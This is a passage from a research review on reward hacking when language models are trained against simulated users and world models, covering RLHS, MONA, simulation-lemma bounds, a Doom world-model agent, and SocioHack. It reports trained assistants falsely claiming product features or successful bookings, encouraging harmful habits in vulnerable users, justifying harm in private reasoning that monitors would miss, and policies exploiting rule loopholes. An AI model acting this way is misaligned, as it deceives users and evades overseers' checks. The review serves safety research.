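4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in reality, and the approval depends on the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in an accurate simulator, and the approval depends on the result.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

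RLHS is closest to the fourth, because the assistant gives advice and the simulated customer acts on it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an AI can exploit this arrangement by taking the first step of a reward hack and nudging the other party into completing it. This is a serious concern for an adviser, whose job is to influence what the customer does next.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. After the policy acted, a fixed model completed the task, and the result determined the approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The policy could no longer coordinate with its own later actions, but it could still learn outputs that steered the fixed model. They cite this result as evidence against hindsight feedback.

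### How the two sides can answer each other

Liang and colleagues' best reply is that MONA does not solve the problem that led them to hindsight. A false claim of 8K resolution is a single-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, in which an assistant says what the user wants to hear. Their theorem about incentives shows that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards but leaves an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater expect a good outcome, which is how the television assistant earned its high rating.

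Farquhar and colleagues answer that single-step hacks should be left to other methods, particularly scalable oversight, which gives overseers better tools and help for judging what an AI does. The television example also supports their view, because a rater with access to the product table could catch the false claim without simulating the purchase. Much of what hindsight reveals in the shop was already true during the conversation, but the rater had not been told. Simulation adds more when the result depends on what the user does next, such as whether a patient follows complicated instructions correctly.

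The other objection to MONA is that a policy that learns only from what an overseer expects to work will miss good strategies the overseer does not recognise. This is Silver and Sutton's complaint about prejudgement, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it. They say MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like the one that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually detectable, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

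Go has a perfectly specified reward, however, because the rules determine who has won. Suppose an AI sets a shop's prices and finds a pattern of small changes that raises profit in simulation, for reasons nobody can explain. It might have discovered something about customers, or it might be colluding with a competitor's pricing program. An evaluator who sees only the profit would reward it either way. Simulating the outcome helps only if the simulation includes the effects on customers and competitors and the evaluator knows to look for them.

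## What the hindsight experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on advice that is easy to check. Besides the shop, the 2026 version of their paper covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In all three settings, the assistant can see facts about the options that the user cannot.

True utility again runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the best one, with 0 for buying nothing. If the customer does not care about price, every suitable purchase scores 1.

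### Two customers

In one published example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A costs $1,021, B costs $1,816 and C costs $1,486, and all three have only 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback tells the customer that A and C have 8K but B does not. The customer buys A, pleased to have saved $465 compared with C, and scores −1. The assistant trained with partial hindsight says that none of the three has 8K, so the customer buys nothing and scores 0.

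Another customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Televisions A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) can, but the product table does not specify whether C ($953) can. After training on immediate feedback, the assistant claims that all three can, and the customer buys C. Liang and colleagues treat the claim about C as false, so this purchase presumably scores −1. After training with partial hindsight, the assistant says that the table does not specify this feature for C and recommends B, which scores 1. Buying A would have scored 1,475 / 1,807, or about 0.82.

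Honest advice is therefore worth one point to the first customer and two to the second. Even a perfect assistant could not average 1, because some shops stock nothing suitable.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

The main experiments trained Llama-2-7B, a small model released in 2023. Simulated customers rated the service from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1, so that a 3 becomes 0. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO:

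| Training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SimPO, immediate feedback | 0.94 | −0.49 |
| SimPO, partial hindsight | 0.37 | 0.16 |

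During PPO training on immediate feedback, the assistant's ratings rose and utility fell. By the end, the average rating was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5, but at least 71% of customers must have been buying something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero on utility.

With partial hindsight, ratings and utility both rose during training. Liang and colleagues call the final rating of 0.41 high, but it is equivalent to 3.8 out of 5, more than a full point below the misleading assistant's rating. An honest assistant can be expected to get somewhat lower ratings when it tells customers that the shop does not have what they want. But a company that chose between the two assistants by customer ratings would pick the one that causes more bad purchases.

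Liang and colleagues found that immediate feedback did more harm with PPO than with DPO or SimPO, and the difference was statistically significant. A likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new responses and reinforcing those that the reward model scores highly, so it has more chances to find responses that please customers without helping them. DPO and SimPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons. With partial hindsight, all three algorithms ended at nearly the same utility.

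Using the assistant's own model as the world model lowered utility by only 0.06 compared with using the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and utility was still 0.83 higher than with immediate feedback. Llama-3-8B, a newer model, also had high ratings and poor utility when trained with immediate feedback, and partial hindsight again narrowed the gap between the two, with both PPO and DPO.

### The study with 200 people

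Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They picked 10 shopping scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200. In each scenario, 10 people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and 10 used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

Participants could only ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or decide, and they received replies that the researchers had generated in advance. After choosing a product or nothing, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

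| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two assistants about the same. Once they knew the outcome, their satisfaction with the RLHS assistant stayed the same, while their satisfaction with the other assistant fell by more than a point.

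The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to estimate what people bought, assuming nearly every suitable purchase scored close to 1. By this estimate, about 47% of people using the first assistant bought something unsuitable, 31% bought something suitable, and 22% bought nothing. With the RLHS assistant, about 6% bought something unsuitable, 49% bought something suitable, and 45% bought nothing. The RLHS assistant therefore helped mainly by preventing unsuitable purchases, though it also led to more suitable ones.

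The statistical evidence is weaker than the published tests suggest. The test for utility gives a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which matches a calculation that treats the 100 people in each group as independent. But people in the same scenario drew on the same prepared replies. If an assistant wrongly described a product as cordless, everyone who asked about that feature got the same wrong answer. So the study sampled many people's reactions but only 10 examples of each assistant's behaviour.

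The difference still looks real when counted by scenario. The rate of false claims fell from 80% to 0%, presumably from eight of the ten scenarios to none. If the two assistants were equally likely to make false claims, all eight scenarios where they differed would favour the same assistant less than 1% of the time. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a different ten scenarios could have included more or fewer shops with a suitable product.

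### Whether people reward false claims

The first ratings complicate the explanation for why training on immediate feedback goes wrong. Simulated customers gave the DPO-trained Llama-2-7B the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5 after training on immediate feedback and 3.7 after training with partial hindsight. People gave the two versions of Llama-3-8B 3.74 and 3.69. They rated the honest, hindsight-trained assistant about the same as simulated customers had, but rated the misleading one, trained on immediate feedback, much lower. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the finding from customer service that simulated users tend to rate too generously.

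People's average ratings gave almost no extra reward for false claims, so real human feedback might encourage an assistant to make them less than the simulation did. Liang and colleagues call training on immediate feedback RLHF, but Llama-3.1-70B provided the preferences in their main experiments, which makes the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They cite earlier work in which the two methods gave similar results.

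The averages could also hide an incentive that exists only in some scenarios. People may prefer a false yes to an honest no when nothing in the shop is suitable, whereas both assistants can give good news when something is. Training also compares conversations in pairs, so it could pick up a preference that doesn't show in ratings averaged across scenarios.

People's immediate ratings showed equal satisfaction with an assistant that made false claims in most scenarios and one that made none. Training on these ratings would have done little to teach honesty, even though they gave no extra reward for false claims. Liang and colleagues also found that these ratings were significantly correlated with the true utility of the purchase among users of the truthful assistant, which was trained with RLHS, but not among users of the other one (p = 0.47).

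### How closely the simulated customer matched people

In a separate study, people read conversations from two shops, decided what to buy at each, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. Llama-3.1-70B had made the same comparison to produce the training data. Thirty people judged each of 10 scenarios from the training set, and the researchers took the majority choice as the human answer.

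Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority on all 10 shop preferences, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Liang and colleagues conclude that their simulated feedback closely matches real human behaviour. But with only 10 scenarios, the true rate of agreement on shop preferences could be as low as about 70%.

Majority voting also hides disagreement. If 16 people preferred one shop and 14 the other, the model would get full credit for siding with the 16, just as it would if all 30 had agreed. That may be acceptable for a trainer who wants to please the typical customer, but a high score does not show that the model reproduces the variety among customers. The studies of simulated users found that failing to reproduce this variety was one of the main weaknesses of such models.

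The participants read finished conversations, so this study could not test whether simulated customers ask the questions real people would ask. Someone who forgets to mention 8K or stops listening after hearing a low price would have a different conversation. The main human study did not test this either, because it offered only a few fixed questions.

### How much of the outcome was simulated

The RLHS results would mean more if the world model predicted what happened to the customer than if it only looked up a fact. The appendix of the 2025 version has three prompts for the simulated customer (choosing a product, rating the service, and comparing two shops) but none for the world model. The comparison prompt includes both conversations but no outcomes, so it is evidently the version for immediate feedback.

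The rest of the paper suggests that the world model mostly revealed facts from the product table. Liang and colleagues define the next state of the world in the shop as the product's arrival, and the customer's observation as the "revealed product features". So a language model simulated the conversation and the purchase, but the result of the purchase was largely a fact the researchers had already written down.

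This makes the small world model's success less surprising. Llama-2-7B had to recognise that a product listed with 4K resolution does not meet a requirement for 8K, which is much easier than predicting whether a patient will recover. The result shows that RLHS can work with a weak world model when the answer is in the table.

The exception is products with unspecified features, where the table does not determine the outcome and the world model or the program around it needs a rule. If the rule is to treat unspecified features as absent, the assistant learns not to recommend the product, which is cautious but may make the customer miss a bargain. If the rule is to guess, the assistant may learn from the guesses. If the rule is to use the conversation, the outcome may depend on the assistant's claim about the product. The missing prompt would show which rule was used. Since training with hindsight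 made false claims rare, any influence they had on the outcomes was probably too small to make them worthwhile.

A useful control would show an evaluator the product table right after the conversation, without simulating a purchase. If an assistant trained on those ratings did as well as the RLHS assistant, most of the benefit would come from better-informed evaluators. If it did worse, the simulated purchase would also have helped, perhaps by making the evaluator care about a false claim that would otherwise seem minor.

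Partial hindsight still has a practical advantage over showing the table, because it reveals only what a real customer would learn anyway. Liang and colleagues point out that raters of commercial assistants often cannot see the instructions and information the assistant works from. Even raters who can see everything may lack the time or expertise to foresee a response's consequences.

### Honesty outside the shop

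The researchers also tested whether training on shopping conversations affected truthfulness on other subjects. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both did better on it after RLHS than before any of this training, and worse after training on immediate feedback. HaluEval, which tests for made-up information, and TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness, gave similar results, and Liang and colleagues report that RLHS consistently did better than the baselines on all three benchmarks.

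These benchmarks are valuable because they do not depend on the simulated shop. The TruthfulQA test was multiple choice, so no simulated customer or model judge could inflate the scores. The scores fell after training on immediate feedback, which suggests that an assistant trained to please shoppers can become less truthful about unrelated subjects.

It is less clear what the RLHS assistant learned. In the shop, hindsight rewards answers such as "none of these has 8K" and "the table does not specify this". A general habit of caution could raise scores on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are confident statements of popular myths. That would be a real improvement, but it would not necessarily make the assistant better at giving advice when too much caution can do harm, such as when a student asks whether to take a difficult course that they would pass.

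### Larger models and harder outcomes

All these results come from Liang and colleagues, who developed RLHS. They presented the core experiments, with PPO, DPO and human users, at a workshop in 2024. Their assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were much weaker than today's leading models.

A stronger assistant would probably be less likely to call a 4K television 8K, especially if its developers had trained it to be truthful. Immediate feedback might then do less damage than it did to Llama-2-7B. But a stronger assistant could find subtler ways to earn high ratings, such as praising a suitable product without mentioning a cheaper one. Partial hindsight would often miss this, as it did with the $770 dishwasher. Experiments with small models cannot show which effect would be larger.

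The restaurant and course settings add variety to the subject matter, but they do not make the outcome much harder to determine, because a table can record whether a restaurant serves vegetarian food or a course has an exam. To reward advice based on whether a particular diner will enjoy the meal or a particular student will finish the course, the world model would have to predict the outcome, and the assistant could be trained on wrong predictions.

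Liang and colleagues describe one possible use without a table of outcomes. A model helping with scientific mathematics might write a proof that works only under the conditions the user specified, and a rushed evaluator might not notice the limitation. The hindsight simulation would generate further problems, including unusual cases, and have the model test its proof on them before the evaluator rates it. A mathematical check could determine the outcome, so the method would not have to rely on the world model to predict it. The choice of test problems would still matter, because an evaluator who saw only easy cases could approve a proof that fails on hard ones.

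The tutoring experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues already reward a less predictable outcome, since no table lists how a student will answer after a lesson. However, they used only simulated students. The RLHS study tested its assistant with real people but took their outcomes from a table. A stronger test of hindsight simulation would reward advice using outcomes that a model had to predict, then follow real users for long enough to see whether the advice had helped.

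## How training exploits a simulator

A model that predicts outcomes will get some of them wrong. Training then reinforces every response that scores well, including those that score well only because of a wrong prediction. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), for example, a language model predicts how well an agent's research solution would perform, so nobody has to run it. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so training raises the predicted score instead of the true one.

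### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value in reality. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives it in this form:

```
| J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |  ≤  2 γ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²
```

*J*(π) is the expected discounted sum of policy π's rewards, where γ is the discount factor and no reward exceeds *R*_max in absolute value. The per-step error ε is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality.

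The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is squared in the bound because a rollout can go wrong at any step and then collect wrong rewards at every later step. With ε = 0.02 and *R*_max = 1, the bound is 3.6 for an effective horizon of 10 steps, where a policy's value lies between −10 and 10. For 100 steps the bound is 396, which guarantees nothing, because values then lie between −100 and 100 and can't differ by more than 200. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth in the bound as the reason some researchers use simulated rollouts of fewer than 10 steps.

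Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a version of the lemma that can't be improved even by a constant factor. The bound grows less than proportionally with the error per step, ε, because a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. But if rewards run from 0 to 1 and a rollout never recovers from an error, a 2% error per step over an effective horizon of 100 steps can still make the estimated value wrong by 66 out of a possible 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

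When there is only one reward, at the end of the rollout, the error grows with the number of steps *H* and not with its square. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives

```
| simulated score − true value |  ≤  ε_eval + min( 1, H × ε_sim )
```

where ε_eval is the evaluator's average error on the simulated end states. A trainer who picks the candidate with the highest simulated score can lose up to twice this amount compared with picking the best candidate. With a perfect evaluator and a 2% error per step, the possible loss is 0.2 after 5 steps. After 30 steps, the formula gives 1.2, which is more than the whole range of the reward.

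These bounds assume that the per-step error stays below ε in every situation, which a high average accuracy does not guarantee. Another version of the lemma uses the average error on recorded data, but it adds a term for how far the policy differs from the one that produced the recordings. That term grows as training changes the policy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, uses the term "hallucination drift" for the resulting failure, in which the agent reaches states outside the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies stop resembling those of any real environment.

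### Why the best score is usually too high

Even purely random errors distort a choice. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to one prompt. Their true values *v* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent error *e* with the same distribution. Then

```
score of a response:       s = v + e,  with standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41
highest of 16 scores:      E[ max s ] ≈ 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50
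error in that score:       E[ e | s ] = s / 2 ≈ 1.25
true value behind it:      2.50 − 1.25 ≈ 1.25
```

The 1.77 is the average highest value among 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. The simulator is unbiased across all 16 responses, but because true values and errors vary equally, the winner's score is, on average, twice its true value. Choosing by score still helps, since the winner is on average 1.25 better than an average response, though a perfect simulator would pick one 1.77 better.

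The error's effect on training depends on whether it is random or caused by the response. If it is random, simulating the winning response again produces a new error, and the response's expected score falls to 1.25. Such errors largely cancel over many updates. But an error caused by the response, such as the simulator treating a false claim of 8K resolution as true, recurs each time the response is simulated.

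Errors like those in the example reduce the benefit of searching but never make it harmful. A rare, large fault can. Suppose that one response in 1,000 also triggers a fault that adds 10 points whatever its true value. The fault adds only 0.01 points to the average score, and a test on a few hundred random responses would probably miss it. The expected results of picking the highest score are:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value without the fault |
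|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Searching more candidates leads to better responses, up to 100 candidates. At 1,000, the winner usually wins because of the fault, and its true value has dropped while its score has doubled. Reinforcement learning also searches widely, although it does not pick one winner from a fixed set. Each assistant in Suh and colleagues' study trained on about 100,000 simulated conversations.

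A simulator is also more likely to be wrong about the outputs that training leads to. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

### Simulators that rank policies wrongly

A trainer can live with a simulator that gets every value wrong, as long as it puts the policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, therefore defines exploitation by order. A simulator is exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

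```
J_real(π) > J_real(π′)   but   J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)
```

Across all policies, including those that behave differently at different times, a simulator either ranks every pair exactly as reality does or reverses at least one, except in the degenerate case where every policy has the same value. It can't score some unequal policies as equal and keep the rest in order. The same paper proves that exploitation is also practically unavoidable for large sets of policies whose behaviour depends only on the current state.

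Restricting the choice to a few policies doesn't guarantee safety either. It does help with reward functions, because under mild conditions any finite set of policies has an imperfect reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two of them. The paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for simulators. The results differ because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

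However, a simulator counts as exploitable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of policies, including two terrible policies with almost the same value that training would never have to choose between. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but doesn't show how much harm to expect. Under a looser definition that tolerates small reversals, the paper derives a horizon within which exploitation can't happen.

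### An agent trained inside a model of a game

Researchers knew about the problem long before anyone used language models as simulators. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive a scene from the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. The agent's controller, which had only 1,088 parameters, then practised entirely inside the network's predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

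In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. Neither trick worked in the actual game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, which sets how random the network's predictions are:

| Temperature in training | Score in the simulated game | Score in the actual game |
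|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent had an almost perfect score in simulation but did worse than random play in the actual game. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it could score well without finding a trick and had no chance to learn to dodge. The network gave the start of a fireball some probability, but sampling at this temperature never produced one. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made tricks less reliable. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the actual one, and the agent scored higher in the actual game than in simulation. Above that, the simulation became too hard to learn from.

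Ha and Schmidhuber thought the agent could exploit the network so efficiently because it could see the network's internal state. A policy that writes its own tool results, as in EnvACE, has a similar advantage. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment as an early milestone and notes that later systems such as Dreamer build randomness and a memory of past observations into the simulator's state.

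### Falling performance with a language model as the customer

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect of temperature for simulated users. Its training tasks come with executable databases, and a program rather than a model computes the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one. But DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer, and an agent can learn which phrases make that particular model give extra hints or respond more favourably.

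In one run, the simulated customer had a temperature of 0.1, so it reacted to the same message in nearly the same way each time. In another, the temperature was 1.0 and the customer's reactions varied more. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and sooner. But on tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer, that agent's performance rose and then declined, while the other agent's held steady.

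The database in these runs was accurate, and so was the check on it. If a simulated customer volunteers a booking number that a real customer would have had to look for, the agent still completes the task, and the reward is correct for that conversation. But such conversations happen more often in the simulator than they would with real customers, and no check of the final database can detect that.

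This evidence compares two training runs, and the test used another simulated customer rather than people. The comparison also raises a question about *LOGIGEN*'s headline results, in which reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's tau2-bench score from 53.5% to 71.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so some of the gain may depend on that simulated customer. Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant similarly made a large gain with its own simulator that did not carry over to people.

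Training with less helpful simulated users does not always prepare an agent for such users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with ideal simulated users to agents trained with weaker ones. Among the 4-billion-parameter agents, those trained with weak users did no better on tau2-bench when the test user was weak. Their scores dropped less when the test user changed from ideal to weak, but only because they had scored lower with ideal users.

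### Learning to manipulate the simulated user

An agent that learns to extract hints still does the customer's task, but a policy can also earn a high rating by changing what the user believes or wants. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how far this would go if developers trained an assistant on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

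They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained for safety. Another copy of the same model rated most of the conversations, and GPT-4o-mini rated the rest. After each round, the researchers updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single conversations marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Then they collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

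| Setting | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, which made the user more likely to go ahead |
| The user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

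The assistant learned these habits within a few rounds, although it had rarely shown them before. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The false booking resembles the false claim of 8K resolution. A simulated outcome that met the independence condition would expose the false booking, because the user would arrive at the airport without a ticket.

#### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

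In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore split these users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit. The others were described as independent and rewarded sound advice.

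When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The small share offers little protection because the assistant can tell the groups apart, and how it treats one group doesn't reduce its reward from the other. It therefore earns the most reward by treating them differently. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so the assistant evidently did not depend on that clue.

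An average over all users would hide the problem. With 2% of users gameable, the trained assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when all users were gameable, the scores often hardly changed.

#### Remedies that moved the problem

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The assistant scored better on the benchmarks, however, so the added examples mainly made the problem harder to detect.

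They also had GPT-4o-mini veto conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they tried using vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder for a judge to object to. For instance, it questioned whether the weather was right for the trip.

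In two of the settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

When the researchers let a trained assistant reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though they had not trained this reasoning directly. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would therefore often find none.

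#### How much depends on the simulated ratings

No real users took part, for reasons of cost and ethics. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. They call one setting unrealistic because its users always had a good experience after taking the harmful action.

Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. The booking task requires a still weaker assumption, because the interface hides failed tool calls and anyone might give a good rating for a false confirmation. If real users do react this way, the simulator is accurate, and the mistake is treating their ratings as a measure of what is good for them. Otherwise, the policy has exploited an error in the simulator.

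A policy might exploit other faults in simulated users. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately built one user that favoured a particular agent by excusing its errors, and another that stayed dissatisfied whatever the agent did. They did not train any agents with these users, but the likely effects differ. A user who is never satisfied gives GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. If the user approves broken work, correct work earns no extra reward, so any penalty for length or time favours the quickest way to produce something broken. If the favouritism depends on style, the policy can learn to write like the favoured agent.

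### Accurate consequences and the wrong goal

A policy can also do harm when the simulator makes no mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid worlds from 2017 in which a program moves the agent correctly and keeps two scores. The agent sees one, the observed reward, while the other is hidden and measures what the designers wanted. In one world, a supervisor is sometimes present, and a shortcut leads through a hazardous area. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, because it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

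They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. That reward rose reliably, while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one.

The researchers deliberately told the models nothing about the goal, so a low hidden score may only mean that a model didn't know what they wanted. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps of a racetrack, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. But a reasoning version of the model reached 48.4 without being told. A model can also score well by accident. In another world, the reasoning version did well at not resisting a shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

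### SocioHack

The same failure could have larger consequences when the reward depends on a system of rules. Tax codes and hospital payment schemes reward measurable results, and people sometimes find loopholes that let them collect the reward while defeating the rule's purpose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems built to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning would find such loopholes without being told to look for them.

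Thirty-two of the systems reconstruct real regulations as they stood before an amendment closed a known loophole. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented institutions into fictional worlds. In each system:

1. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the way points are awarded and a list of loopholes already closed. It writes a plan for scoring as many points as possible.
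2. Gemini 3 Flash, as the simulator, converts the plan into actions from a fixed list. The policy never sees this list.
3. The simulator works out the consequences from a written description of how each action changes the situation, which the policy doesn't see either, and calculates the points.
4. A plan that uses a closed loophole gets no reward. Other plans get more reward if they outscore the rest of their group or the best plan so far.
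5. A model writes a new rule against each successful exploit and adds it to the list for the next round.

Each system gets 10 rounds of six plans. Writing down the consequences in advance keeps the simulator from generating new ones for each plan, which makes the rewards more consistent than a model's general opinion of a plan would be.

A judge model then compared the plans with the amendments that regulators had made. Recall is the share of these amendments that at least one plan would have made necessary, and precision is the share of plans that match an amendment. With the same budget of 60 plans per system, the results in percent were:

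| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, invented | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans from the untrained model | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, where it raised recall by 7.5 percentage points. But the untrained model had already found more than half of the known loopholes in those rules when asked to maximise points. On the fictional systems, the trained policy found fewer of the planted loopholes than plain sampling did. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model told to maximise points will exploit badly written rules, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates this tendency.

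The usual safeguards were mostly ineffective. Models often refused when the researchers directly asked them to find a loophole, but almost never when the task was to score points. When asked to review the trained policy's exploits, the model recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the policy found.

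A more accurate simulator would not fix this, because a plan that exploits an accurate copy of a rule is likely to work against the real rule too.

### Whether the policy was gaming SocioHack's simulator

A high score in SocioHack could also come from wording that misleads Gemini 3 Flash. Liu and colleagues ran several checks for this.

Eight annotators judged whether the simulator had reasonably converted each of 64 plans into actions, with two annotators per plan. They accepted the conversion in 115 of 128 judgements (89.8%). The simulator had recorded no action for 18 of the plans, and both annotators accepted all of those. For the other 46 plans, the acceptance rate was 85.9%, and both annotators accepted the conversion for only 34 of them. The annotators could read the simulator's reasoning, which may have made its conclusions seem more natural.

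This check covers step 2 of the procedure. The annotators did not see the simulated consequences or the score, so they could not have noticed a mistake in either. Training can exploit the simulator even if only some of the plans are wrong in the policy's favour, and an error rate of 10% to 15% makes that possible.

Another test measured whether the policy model could predict how plans would fare in the simulator. The researchers showed it 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, in which only one plan had earned points. They presented each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick the plan it read first.

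Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy targeted the rules and not the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak, because a policy can exploit a fault without recognising it. Reinforcement learning only has to make high-scoring plans more common. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had 1,088 parameters and couldn't answer questions, yet it learned to extinguish fireballs. The result also counts against a deliberate search for loopholes, since a model that knew which features of the rules made a plan succeed should have picked the better plan more often.

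The precision figure is more persuasive because it measures plans against amendments that regulators wrote without the simulator. About nine in ten plans for the historical rules matched one of these amendments. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled comparisons, although the annotators had agreed with each other on only 83 before a third person settled the rest. In some of its mistakes, the judge counted a plan as a match when the plan only obeyed the amended rule.

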